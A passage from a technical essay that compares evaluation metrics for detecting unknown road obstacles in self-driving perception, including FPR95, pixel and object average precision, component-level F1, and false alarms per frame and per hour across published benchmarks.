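| Test set | Higher average precision | Lower FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | Road inpainting (0.526, 47.1%) | Image resynthesis (0.372, 4.7%) |
| RoadAnomaly21 | RbA (0.909, 11.6%) | RbA with OoDDINO (0.856, 7.7%) |
| PANIC | Con2MAV (0.957, 35.3%) | SAFe (0.949, 23.4%) |
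| STU, validation | ReinSeg, LIDO trainable (0.400, 51.8%) | ReinSeg, LIDO fixed (0.357, 10.6%) |

In the PANIC row, average precision differs by less than 0.01, while FPR95 differs by a third. A developer who chose the detector with the higher average precision would gain almost nothing at high thresholds and get many more false alarms at low ones.

### What a score close to zero still distinguishes

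On RoadObstacle21, FPR95 has fallen by a factor of 20 since 2021. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) trained a detector on street images with background objects moved onto the road, so that it would learn to recognise things in the wrong place as well as things with an unfamiliar texture. The detector reached an average precision of 0.906 and an FPR95 of 0.07%. SAFe then reached 0.955 and 0.04% in September 2026. The last column of this table gives the precision calculated from each rate, using the formula given earlier and the pixel shares of the test set.

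| Detector | Average precision | FPR95 | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy (2021) | 0.851 | 0.8% | 27% |
| RbA (2023) | 0.918 | 0.5% | 37% |
| UNO (2024) | 0.932 | 0.2% | 59% |
| OoDDINO with RbA (2025) | 0.945 | 0.05% | 85% |
| LARAD (2026) | 0.906 | 0.07% | 81% |
| SAFe (2026) | 0.955 | 0.04% | 88% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.07% makes most flagged pixels correct instead of wrong, though the difference is small compared with road inpainting's 47%. LARAD nonetheless has a lower average precision than RbA, either because more of its false positives have very high scores or because it ranks the last 5% of obstacle pixels very low. The two numbers are not enough to determine which, and the second would be much worse for safety.

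Differences among the newest detectors are harder to interpret. At LARAD's FPR95 of 0.07%, the false positives cover an area equal to 23% of the obstacles' area. A band two pixels wide around an obstacle of 40 by 40 pixels has 336 pixels, or 21% of the obstacle's area. LARAD's false positives could therefore be little more than a thin margin around the obstacles, which would be harmless, or they could form a few solid patches on empty road, any of which might make a car brake. FPR95 is the same in both cases. An improvement from 0.07% to 0.04% may reflect only tighter outlines.

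Rounding also matters at this level. *SAFe* lists several competitors with an FPR95 of 0.1%, which could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. Precision at 95% recall would be 85% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. *SAFe* also lists RbA at 0.951 and 0.1%, while Mu and colleagues give 0.918 and 0.5% for a method of the same name. The entries may come from different versions of RbA, but the gap between them is larger than most gaps between rival methods.

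LARAD still has plenty of room to improve on other test sets, with an FPR95 of 2.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 11.6% on FS Lost & Found, where PixOOD gets 0.54%. Mu and colleagues attribute the weak result on FS Lost & Found to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles in that set. A detector with a rate of 0.07% on one set of road obstacles can therefore have a much higher rate on another.

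### From a rate to a number of points

An FPR95 of 10% can mean many false positives when most points are ordinary. The STU validation data in *ReinSeg* consist of 1,960 laser scans with 193,879,969 scored points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. That is about 99,000 points per scan, about 45 of them anomalous, so an FPR95 of 10% would mean an average of about 9,900 false positives per scan.

Zhang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 10.61%, which means the detector flags 20.55 million ordinary points. In an average scan, it flags 42 anomalous points and about 10,500 ordinary ones, a precision of 0.4%. LIDO alone has an FPR95 of 34.85% and flags 67.54 million ordinary points, or about 34,500 per scan.

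ReinSeg thus removes more than two thirds of the false alarms, but too many remain for a car to brake for each one. Of the 20.55 million ordinary points, 19.84 million lie on the road surface, where a false obstacle does the most harm. Zhang and colleagues describe the flagged points as a set that a later stage has to screen. This is reasonable if that stage can reject about 250 false points for each true one and keep nearly all of the true ones.

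A detector would need an FPR95 of about 0.043% on the STU scans to flag no more ordinary points than anomalous ones. SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% on RoadObstacle21 comes with a precision of 88%, but the same rate on STU would give a precision of only about 52%, because anomalies are much rarer there. Reporting the number of false positive points per scan makes this clear without a formula and would add only one column to a paper's table.

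### Other recall levels and the reverse metric

The same calculation works at any recall level. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers fix recall at 80%, and others report the true negative rate at 95% recall, which is 100% minus FPR95.

A lower recall level can change the winner. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, compared their detector Clipomaly with an older one, Maskomaly, on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images from the web:

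| Detector | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clipomaly | 6.8% | 14.9% |
| Maskomaly | 12.0% | 12.9% |

Clipomaly has a clearly lower false positive rate than Maskomaly at 90% recall and a slightly higher one at 95%. Raising recall from 90% to 95% adds false positives on another 8% of the ordinary pixels for Clipomaly, but on less than 1% for Maskomaly. For someone who needs 97% recall, this difference in slope is more informative than the rates at either recall level. It suggests Maskomaly, even though Clipomaly has the higher average precision (0.847 against 0.709).

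Reichard and colleagues argue that false positives matter less for Clipomaly because it also labels what it flags, so even a wrongly flagged pixel has a meaningful label. This helps if the label is correct and the planning software uses it, but FPR95 doesn't measure either condition.

Raising the recall level to 99% makes the test stricter but does not remove its bias towards large objects. In the example with the pallet and the stones, the detector may now miss 100 pixels instead of 500, which is still enough to miss five stones completely. At 99.9%, it would have to detect at least part of every stone. But such high levels also require very exact outlines. The outermost ring of a square obstacle 300 pixels wide makes up 1.3% of its area, so a detector that drew the outline one pixel too tight would fail to reach 99% recall on that obstacle. The threshold would also depend on the lowest-scoring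 1% of the anomaly pixels, which may all belong to one badly lit object or to a labelling error.

*SAFe* calls recall at a 5% false positive rate TPR5 and describes it as complementary to FPR95. Papers that treat normal images as positives report 1 − TPR5 under the name FPR95, because their figure is the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate. In the example with 200 images, the detector finds 40 of the 100 anomalous images at that rate, so TPR5 is 40% and the FPR95 with normal images as positives is 60%.

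TPR5 is 95% and 94% for the two rankings of 1,000 anomaly pixels, so it reflects their similarity and does not jump where FPR95 does. It can jump elsewhere, though. If 4.9% of the ordinary pixels outrank all the anomalies and the rest fall below them, TPR5 is 100%, but if 5.1% outrank them, it is 0%. An engineer can also set the threshold for TPR5 from ordinary images, without any examples of unknown objects.

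A 5% false positive rate is a very loose limit for rare obstacles, since on RoadObstacle21 it allows 16 false positive pixels for every obstacle pixel. The best detectors on that dataset stay far below this limit at 95% recall, so their TPR5 must lie between 95% and 100%. Within that range, TPR5 still measures how much of the remaining 5% of obstacle pixels a detector can find if it may flag more of the road, which FPR95 does not. A limit of 0.1% would be closer to a tolerable rate for a car.

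### The case for a fixed high recall, and against 95%

FPR95 evaluates all detectors at the same miss rate, so their false alarms can be compared. Mu and colleagues call it "a critical safety metric for autonomous driving" because it measures false alarms at high recall. It has the form that Hodge and colleagues recommend for a safety requirement, and it is easy to explain to someone who has never seen a precision-recall curve.

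These arguments support fixing recall at a high level, but not at 95% in particular. Whether a car can safely miss 5% of the obstacle pixels depends on which pixels they are. A recall of 90% might be enough if the missed pixels are the rims of obstacles, but even 99% might be too low if they are whole stones or a distant tyre.

Reporting the false positive rate at a single recall level also gives developers an incentive to ignore the hardest pixels. Suppose an engineer adds a filter that deletes every detection smaller than 50 pixels. In the test set with the pallet, the filter would erase all twenty stones along with every small false alarm on the road. The detector could still reach 95% recall on the pallet, so its FPR95 would stay the same or improve. Reporting the rate at 90%, 95% and 99% recall would reveal the problem, because the stones make up 4% of the anomaly pixels and the detector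 could no longer reach 99% recall at any usable threshold. If the stones made up only 0.5% of the pixels, none of the three rates would reveal the loss.

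## Scoring connected regions instead of pixels

Pixel-level average precision and FPR95 give a pallet that covers 9,600 pixels 120 times the weight of a stone that covers 80, whereas region metrics count each object once. Chan and colleagues included region metrics in SegmentMeIfYouCan because, in practice, a detector has to find every anomalous region, regardless of size.

### From flagged pixels to an F1 score

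The calculation uses a mask of flagged pixels, so someone has to choose a threshold first. The benchmark's software then divides both the detector's mask and the annotators' mask into components. Two pixels with the same label belong to the same component if they touch along a side or at a corner, so each pixel has up to eight neighbours.

A component can contain several objects or only part of one. Two tyres that touch in the image form a single component, and a post in front of a cow can split the cow into two components. Chan and colleagues accept this because, for a self-driving car, locating the anomalous regions matters more than counting the objects in them. Metrics that count separate objects require an outline of each object.

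The next step measures how well the predictions cover each true component. The usual measure is intersection over union, which divides the pixels that two areas share by the pixels that at least one of them covers. It works badly when one prediction covers two neighbouring objects, because the pixels that correctly lie on the second object count as errors for the first. The benchmark therefore uses an adjusted version, sIoU. Let *k* be a true component, *K* all predicted components that share at least one pixel with it, and *A* all pixels of the other true components. With vertical bars for the number of pixels,

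sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *K*| / |(*k* ∪ *K*) \ *A*|

where the backslash removes the pixels of *A* from the union. For a predicted component *p*, the benchmark uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of its pixels that lie on any true component:

PPV(*p*) = |*p* ∩ true anomaly pixels| / |*p*|

Suppose a prediction of 150 pixels covers 90 pixels of a 100-pixel object, 40 pixels of a 60-pixel object beside it, and 20 pixels of bare road.

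| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overlap, first object | 90 / (100 + 150 − 90) | 0.56 |
| sIoU, first object | 90 / (160 − 40) | 0.75 |
| sIoU, second object | 40 / (60 + 150 − 40 − 90) | 0.50 |
| PPV of the prediction | (90 + 40) / 150 | 0.87 |

The adjustment matters most for a small object next to a large one. In an example from Chan and colleagues, one prediction covers two components, and the smaller one has an ordinary IoU of 0.22 but an sIoU of 0.68.

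A cut-off τ turns these values into counts. A true component is a hit if its sIoU is greater than τ, and a miss otherwise. A predicted component is a false alarm if its PPV is τ or less. The F1 score combines the three counts:

F1(τ) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

At a cut-off of 0.25, both objects in the example are hits and F1 is 1. At 0.50, the second object becomes a miss and F1 falls to 0.67. At 0.75, both are misses and F1 is 0, although the prediction still does not count as a false alarm. Because the result depends so much on the cut-off, Chan and colleagues average F1 over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, as object detection benchmarks do. The mean F1 in the example is 0.76. The benchmark also reports the mean sIoU of all true components and the mean PPV of all predicted ones.

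### 136 missed obstacles behind an FPR95 of 0.8%

Maximized entropy had the best pixel scores of the 11 detectors in the 2021 results on RoadObstacle21, with the highest average precision and the lowest FPR95. It uses pictures from another dataset to supply unfamiliar objects, and trains the network to give nearly equal class probabilities on them. At the benchmark's default threshold, however, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles (35%), even with the lenient cut-off of 0.25.

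The table compares it with four other detectors from the same results. SynBoost adds measures of the network's uncertainty to image resynthesis. Embedding density scores how unusual the network's internal features are.

| Detector | Average precision | FPR95 | Misses at 0.25 | False alarms at 0.25 | Misses at 0.75 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 0.851 | 0.8% | 136 | 151 | 247 | 0.542 |
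| SynBoost | 0.703 | 3.1% | 133 | 352 | 286 | 0.404 |
| Road inpainting | 0.526 | 47.1% | 79 | 580 | 240 | 0.402 |
| Image resynthesis | 0.372 | 4.7% | 286 | 743 | 374 | 0.095 |
| Embedding density | 0.008 | 46.4% | 145 | 10,972 | 370 | 0.024 |

Road inpainting has the worst FPR95 in the table, slightly behind embedding density, but it misses the fewest obstacles. It finds 309, compared with 252 for maximized entropy, but produces almost four times as many false alarms. Neither number would be expected from the FPR95 scores.

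Comparing methods by missed obstacles also requires counting their false alarms. Embedding density misses only nine more obstacles than maximized entropy, but it produces about 34 false alarms per image.

Some of the 136 misses are obstacles that maximized entropy partly detected, because an sIoU of 0.2 also counts as a miss. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the count with a cut-off of 0, where a single flagged pixel counts as a hit. The detectors still completely missed a conspicuous number of the small obstacles.

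### The default threshold follows the large obstacles

FPR95 and the region counts evaluate the same detector at different thresholds. By default, the benchmark computes the region metrics at the threshold with the highest pixel F1, without setting a recall target.

For maximized entropy, the two thresholds are far apart. Its precision at 95% recall is about 27%, which gives a pixel F1 of 0.42. Lower thresholds catch more obstacle pixels but flag at least as much road, so pixel F1 stays below 0.5. The best pixel F1 is 0.796, so the default threshold must be stricter and catch fewer than 95% of the obstacle pixels. A car can use only one threshold at a time, and neither number alone describes how the detector would perform at that threshold.

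The default also brings back the bias towards large objects that the region metrics were meant to remove. Suppose a test set contains a 9,600-pixel pallet and five 80-pixel stones. A strict threshold flags exactly the pallet. A looser one flags the pallet, all five stones and a 500-pixel puddle.

| Threshold | Pixel F1 | Objects found | False alarms | Region F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.980 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0.29 |
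| Loose | 0.976 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.92 |

The default rule picks the strict threshold, because the stones together have fewer pixels than the puddle.

Chan and colleagues defend the rule by testing six detectors at different thresholds and recalculating the mean region F1 each time. Most detectors came close to their best F1 at the default threshold. The largest shortfalls were 0.028 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.041 on RoadObstacle21. The default is therefore a reasonable way to get a good F1 from a score map, and participants may submit their own masks instead. The test only measured how far the default fell short of the best F1, so it does not show that the default is suitable for high recall.

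Shoeb and colleagues object to the default practice of choosing the threshold on the test set, because developers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to find the best threshold for a real road. They add that some detectors work well only within a narrow range of scores, so a small change in the threshold can ruin the result. Metrics computed at the best threshold don't show this. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* makes a similar criticism and avoids the problem by comparing two learned distributions, one for free road and one for obstacles, and flagging whatever fits the obstacle distribution better.

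Published results for UEM, an add-on module for segmentation networks, suggest how much these choices can matter. Shoeb and colleagues and the *Segment-Level* paper both report an average precision of 0.944 and an FPR95 of 0.1% for it on RoadObstacle21. But Shoeb and colleagues report a lower mean F1 (0.433 against 0.672), a much lower mean PPV (0.412 against 0.768) and a higher mean sIoU (0.579 against 0.498). Since the pixel scores agree, these scores probably differ because the two papers used different thresholds or cleaned up the mask differently.

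### Deleting small predictions

After applying the default threshold, the benchmark deletes every predicted component smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track or 500 pixels on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues introduced this filter to reduce false alarms, and they acknowledge that they chose the sizes from their knowledge of the true components. The filter is optional, but they recommend it to anyone without a better method.

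Without the filter, maximized entropy's false alarms on RoadObstacle21 rise from 158 to 758 at a cut-off of 0.50, and its mean F1 falls from 0.542 to 0.303. Its misses stay at 177, so the filter is not the reason maximized entropy misses so many obstacles.

On Lost and Found without known classes, the filter even decides which of three detectors is best:

| Detector | False alarms with filter | False alarms without | Mean F1 with filter | Mean F1 without |
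|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 646 | 4,852 | 0.569 | 0.252 |
| Maximized entropy | 598 | 2,813 | 0.550 | 0.327 |
| SynBoost | 230 | 535 | 0.530 | 0.477 |

These counts also use a cut-off of 0.50. The order reverses because road inpainting produces thousands of tiny false alarms across the road and SynBoost does not. Shoeb and colleagues criticise the filter because it lets detectors with fragmented output avoid a penalty.

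On this test set, the filter removes more than 4,000 of road inpainting's false alarms and loses only six of the 1,709 obstacles. A developer could reasonably build the same step into a car's software, provided that the car never needs to react to anything as small in the image as the regions the filter removes.

That condition is hard to guarantee, and the other criticism in the 2025 review concerns it. Lost cargo and debris can be small and still dangerous, and a main reason to use segmentation is that it can mark fine detail. On the Fishyscapes validation images, which contain 165 true components, the filter increases the number SynBoost misses from 97 to 107.

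The filter sizes are also larger than the smallest true components, which have 18 pixels on the obstacle track and 122 on the anomaly track. If a detector outlines the 18-pixel obstacle perfectly, the filter deletes the detection and the obstacle counts as a miss. The filter keeps only predictions of at least 50 pixels, so the obstacle's sIoU can be at most 18/50, or 0.36, unless the prediction also covers another obstacle. On the anomaly track, where the minimum is 500 pixels, the same limit for the 122-pixel anomaly is 122/500, or 0.24, so it counts as a miss at all eleven cut-offs.

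### How much overlap a car needs

A car can brake for an obstacle without knowing its exact outline, but the region metrics may count a detection with an inexact outline as a failure. If a detector flags only the lowest quarter of a fallen tree, the tree's sIoU is at most 0.25, and the benchmark counts the tree as missed at every cut-off. With maximized entropy, 111 obstacles count as detected at a cut-off of 0.25 but as missed at 0.75. Some of these partial detections would probably have been enough to make a car slow down.

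Outlines that are too wide can lower the scores even more. Suppose a detector marks an obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels with a margin of three pixels on every side. The prediction has 256 pixels, so both the sIoU and the PPV are 100/256, or 0.39. At a cut-off of 0.50, the benchmark counts this detection as both a miss and a false alarm, even though it is centred exactly on the obstacle. The same margin around an obstacle of 100 by 100 pixels gives 0.89, which is a hit at every cut-off the benchmark uses. Region metrics count each component equally, but small components are still harder to detect by their criteria. Chan and colleagues observed that sIoU rises with component size.

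A cut-off of 0 avoids these failures but creates a worse one. A detector that flags the whole road as a single region is useless, yet it gets a perfect F1 of 1 on any image with an obstacle. The region touches the obstacle, so there are no misses, and its PPV is above 0, so there are no false alarms. The metric therefore needs some overlap requirement.

The benchmark applies the same cut-off to hits and false alarms, but the cut-offs could differ. Using 0 for misses and 0.25 for false alarms would give credit for a partly found tree and still penalise the detector that flags the whole road. For a system that must miss almost nothing, the resulting counts of misses and false alarms would be easier to interpret than an average that includes a cut-off of 0.75, at which a loose outline is penalised as much as an overlooked obstacle.

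### Region scores in 2025 and 2026

The highest region score on RoadObstacle21 is a mean F1 of 0.899, which Liu and colleagues reached in 2025 by combining their OoDDINO with RbA. LR, the best detector in the 2025 review, has 0.784. In 2026, He and colleagues reported 0.701 for VL-Anomaly, which compares image features with text descriptions of the known classes. *SAFe* is missing from the table because it reports average precision over separately outlined objects instead of component F1.

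| Test set | Detector | Average precision | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | OoDDINO with RbA | 0.945 | 0.730 | 0.804 | 0.899 |
| RoadObstacle21 | LR | 0.920 | 0.629 | 0.819 | 0.784 |
| RoadObstacle21 | VL-Anomaly | 0.910 | 0.612 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
| RoadObstacle21 | RbA | 0.951 | 0.533 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Con2MAV | 0.900 | 0.591 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
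| RoadAnomaly21 | UNO | 0.961 | 0.680 | 0.519 | 0.589 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | OoDDINO with RPL | 0.873 | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.561 |
| PANIC | Con2MAV | 0.957 | 0.209 | 0.647 | 0.312 |

RbA has the highest average precision of the 25 entries in the review's table for RoadObstacle21 but ranks only fifth by mean F1. The review's mean F1 scores may not be directly comparable with those from 2021. Maximized entropy has a mean F1 of 0.485 in the review instead of the original 0.542, but its mean sIoU and PPV are unchanged, so the way of averaging over cut-offs has probably changed.

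High scores on one test set do not carry over to others. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* reports the best mean F1 in the table for RoadAnomaly21, but a mean F1 of only 0.312 on its own PANIC images, where Con2MAV has an average precision of 0.957. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) applied the region metrics to four video datasets. The best mean F1 on Lost and Found was 0.467. On AsRO, one of the best detectors had a mean sIoU of 0.168 and a mean F1 of 0.0048, or about 400 misses and false alarms combined for every hit.

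Mean F1 can rise without a method finding more obstacles. When Liu and colleagues added OoDDINO to RbA on RoadAnomaly21, mean F1 rose from 0.468 to 0.549 while mean sIoU fell from 0.557 to 0.462, because the predictions became cleaner but covered less of the true anomalies. Similarly, Con2MAV has a higher F1 than UNO because its predictions are more precise, but UNO covers more of each anomaly on average and may suit a high-recall system better.

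This follows from the formula for F1, in which finding one more obstacle raises the score by (2 − F1)/F1 times as much as removing one false alarm. For maximized entropy at a cut-off of 0.25, where F1 is 0.637, the ratio is 2.1. At an F1 of 0.9 it is 1.2, so the penalties for a miss and a false alarm become more nearly equal as a detector improves.

The detector with the top score, a mean F1 of 0.899, could still miss about 70 of the 388 obstacles, averaged over the cut-offs. That figure assumes no false alarms, in which case the detector would find about 82% of the obstacles. If there are any false alarms, the same F1 means that it misses fewer. The actual number of misses is unclear because the newer papers' comparison tables list sIoU, PPV and F1 but not the miss counts, which Chan and colleagues reported in 2021.

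A detector can have the best F1 and still systematically miss obstacles. On Lost and Found without known classes, LR has the best mean F1 in the 2025 review, 0.726, and a mean PPV of 0.959, but it has to flag every ordinary pixel to reach 95% recall. The *Segment-Level* paper, which introduced LR, attributes this to the Segment Anything Model, a general model that outlines whatever lies at a given point in an image. LR queries the model at a regular grid of points, so a small obstacle between the points may never get its own outline. LR then treats the obstacle as road, which happens to more than 5% of the obstacles.

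## Counting detected objects and false alarms

An F1 score combines misses and false alarms, so a drop in one can hide a rise in the other. The first papers on detecting lost cargo reported misses and false alarms separately, years before the region metrics existed.

### Lost and Found and its successors

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera and colleagues searched stereo image pairs for patches that stand up from the road surface. Their detectors output Stixels, narrow upright boxes of fixed width, so a wide obstacle gets several side by side. They measured the share of each true object's pixels that the Stixels covered, weighting every object equally. They counted a Stixel as a false positive if more than half of it lay on free road.

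The best detectors covered an average of about 40% of each obstacle, with an average of three false positives per frame. A detector could reach that coverage by covering 40% of every obstacle, which would probably be enough to brake for all of them, or by covering 40% of the obstacles completely and missing the rest.

Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*, removed this ambiguity by reporting a detection rate on the same dataset. An object counts as detected if at least one Stixel lies mostly on it. They call this rule optimistic and treat the result as an approximate upper bound. They also reported the share of frames with at least one false positive:

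| Detector | Objects detected | False positives per frame | Frames with a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Stixel method | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| Stereo geometry | 55.4% | 0.573 | 28.0% |
| Neural network | 73.8% | 0.103 | 5.3% |
| Geometry and network must agree | 42.1% | 0.009 | 0.3% |
| Either one is enough | 84.1% | 0.669 | 30.4% |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 0.496 | 24.4% |

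The older Stixel method produced no false positives in 40% of the frames and about 69 in each of the others, mostly where it had misjudged the shape of the road. A car would probably brake once for a frame with false positives, whether there were two or 69. Of the last two columns, the share of affected frames is therefore the better guide to how often the car would react, while the average number of false positives indicates how much work later stages would have.

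The rows on combining the two detectors are the most useful for a system that must miss almost nothing. Requiring both detectors to agree nearly eliminates false positives but misses half of the objects that the "either" rule finds. The weighted combination produces a quarter fewer false positives than the "either" rule and lowers the detection rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

These counts also depend on how false positives near true obstacles are scored. Ramos and colleagues ignored those within 10 pixels of a true obstacle, because an outline that is slightly too wide does no harm. With this margin, the stereo detector's false positives fell from 5 per frame to about 0.5, so about nine out of ten had been at the edges of real obstacles.

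Gupta, Javed and colleagues (2018), in *MergeNet*, counted connected regions instead of Stixels. Their network detected 82.1% of the objects with 0.76 false regions per frame. Their comparison table lists 5 false positives per frame for the stereo detector, counted without the margin, and 0.103 for the earlier neural network, counted with it. One wide false region can also correspond to several false Stixels. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their false positives cannot be compared with those in the more recent of the two earlier papers because the definitions differ.

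They describe their detection rule as stricter because it requires an overlap of 50%. But their definition requires more than half of the predicted region to lie on the object, rather than more than half of the object to be covered by the prediction. A predicted fragment of a few pixels could therefore pass, much as a single Stixel could in the earlier paper.

### From frames to hours

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a rate of 0.1 false alarms per frame, a car that responds to every false alarm would respond to 3,600 an hour, or one a second. To reduce this to one an hour, the rate would have to be about 0.00003 per frame.

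Ordinary roads produce far fewer false alarms than the Lost and Found dataset, whose makers deliberately included rare difficulties such as drawings on the road and uneven surfaces. Ramos and colleagues report that their combined system produced one false positive every 2 km in practice. At 50 km/h and the system's 22 frames a second, that is 25 false positives an hour, or about one in 3,200 frames, compared with one in every two frames on the dataset.

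A false alarm rate measured on difficult scenes can be more than a thousand times higher than the rate in ordinary driving. Estimating false alarms per hour requires long recordings of ordinary roads, including many hours in which nothing happens.

Even 25 false alarms an hour would be too many for a car that brakes for each one, although some of them lie outside its path. Ramos and colleagues found that the stereo detector alone produced false positives in the driving corridor about a quarter as often as elsewhere in the image. If the same ratio applied to the combined system, about five of the 25 would be in the car's path.

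### How tracking changes the rate

Tracking links the detections of one object in successive frames. The software can then respond once per track instead of once per detection, and it can wait until a track has lasted, say, three frames before responding. How much this reduces false alarms depends on whether they appear only briefly or persist across frames.

Suppose each frame has a 10% chance of a false alarm, independently of earlier frames. The probability that three given consecutive frames all have one is 0.1³, or 0.001. At 10 frames per second, requiring three consecutive alarms before responding would reduce false responses from 3,600 an hour to about 36, and to fewer still if the three alarms must be in the same place.

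But a detector may flag a manhole cover in every frame until the car has passed it. If each false alarm lasts three seconds, or 30 frames, the 3,600 detections belong to 120 tracks. The three-frame rule removes none of them, and the car responds 120 times an hour. Two detectors with the same false alarm rate per frame can therefore make the car respond at very different rates.

Waiting for a third frame also delays warnings about real obstacles. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and at 100 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of finding an obstacle in each frame, the chance of finding it in three given frames in a row is 12.5%. The detector gets more chances as the car approaches, but the car then has less room to stop. Small, distant obstacles are the most likely to be missed in some frames, so requiring three detections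 in a row can remove the earliest warnings along with the false alarms.

Linking detections between frames is a separate problem. In *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe inconsistent predictions in consecutive frames as a weakness of earlier detectors. They match detections between frames using the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the road's edges seem to meet, and then smooth the results over the clip.

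*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) links detections simply by their overlap, and its tracking accuracy on two video sets of unknown objects is negative. The paper attributes this to the linking step, because moving objects travel too far between frames for their outlines to overlap. That can't be the whole explanation under the usual definition of tracking accuracy:

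tracking accuracy = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / true objects

Objects and errors are both counts summed over all frames. In any frame, a true object can be missed or switch identity, but not both, so the result can be negative only if there are false positives.

A detector can be consistent across frames without being accurate. For example, one that flags the whole road in every frame is perfectly consistent. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* notes that a consistency score for the obstacle class alone favors methods with many false positives, so the paper combines it with a consistency score for the background.

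### Average precision over whole objects

Most recent work on unknown objects uses object average precision instead of separate counts. The annotators outline every object, and the detector returns a list of outlines, each with a confidence score. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a required overlap, such as 50%, measured as intersection over union.
2. Sort the predictions from all images by confidence.
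3. Go down the list. A prediction is a hit if it overlaps enough with a true object that no earlier prediction has matched. Otherwise it is a false alarm.
4. Add up the precision at each hit and divide by the number of true objects, so that an object without a match adds nothing.
5. Repeat this for required overlaps of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%, and average the ten results.

Suppose a test set has four objects. The detector's two most confident predictions overlap with the first two objects by 88% and 72%. The third prediction marks a shadow, and the fourth overlaps with the third object by 56%. The detector misses the fourth object.

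| Required overlap | Objects matched | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 3 | 0.69 |
| 60–70% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 75–85% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90–95% | 0 | 0 |

The mean over all ten overlaps is 0.36, although the detector found three of the four objects with one false alarm. Papers often also report the value at 50% overlap, called AP50, which is 0.69 here.

*UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) compares object average precision with pixel average precision on the 188 objects in the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. It computes both metrics for a detector that finds only the largest objects. When the detector found the 25 largest, or 13% of the total, object average precision was 0.138, close to the share of objects found, while pixel average precision was 0.690. Pixel average precision can therefore be fairly high even when a detector misses most of the objects.

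The UGainS method picks points in regions with high anomaly scores and passes them to the Segment Anything Model. To find the method's upper limit, Nekrasov and colleagues replaced these points with one point at the centre of every true object. Object average precision still reached only 0.499. It was 0.776 when the required overlap was 50%, so stricter overlap requirements accounted for more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

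### OoDIS and the best scores so far

Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced *OoDIS*, a shared benchmark that uses object average precision. They outlined each anomaly separately in 787 test images (100 from RoadAnomaly21, 412 from RoadObstacle21 and 275 from Fishyscapes Lost & Found), for a total of 1,735 objects. The evaluation includes objects as small as 10 pixels and discards predictions that lie largely in void areas.

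Separating the objects raised the count in RoadAnomaly21 from 262 components to 739 objects, since a flock of sheep can contain several dozen animals. RoadObstacle21 went from 388 components to 557 objects, but part of that increase may come from having more images, as the original count covered only 327 images.

UGainS was the best of the three methods in the first OoDIS results. Its object average precision was 0.085 for objects below 1,000 pixels and 0.344 for those between 1,000 and 10,000. In the benchmark's second task, detectors draw a rectangular box around each object instead of an exact outline.

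Scores on both tasks have risen since. *SAFe* has the best results for outlines, and SynOE-OD has the best for boxes. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) introduced SynOE-OD in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street scenes and trained ordinary object detectors to recognise them as one additional class. The table gives the best version of SynOE-OD on each test set.

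| Test set | Outlines: UGainS | Outlines: SAFe | Boxes: UGainS | Boxes: SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.272 | 0.417 | 0.081 | 0.576 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.114 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 0.294 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.156 | 0.392 |

On RoadObstacle21, SAFe has a pixel average precision of 0.955 but an object average precision of 0.417. Object average precision rises to 0.667 when the required overlap is 50%, so imprecise outlines explain part of the gap. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image, enough time for a camera running at 10 frames per second to capture another 77.

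Ilyas and colleagues also published the raw counts for one version of their detector, which are more informative about safety than the averages. On RoadObstacle21, it found 474 of the 557 obstacles and produced 471 false alarms, slightly more than one per image. On RoadAnomaly21, it found 419 objects, missed 312 and produced 1,222 false alarms, about 12 per image.

### Objections to object average precision

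Object average precision removes the advantage of large objects, but like the pixel version it favours the top of the ranking. The last 28 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 can add at most 0.05 to the score. In experiments with UGainS, raising the number of sampled points from 20 to 300 lowered object average precision from 0.308 to 0.244. Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that the additional points may find more small objects but also produce more false alarms. A developer using this metric would choose 20 points over 300, even if sampling 300 missed fewer obstacles.

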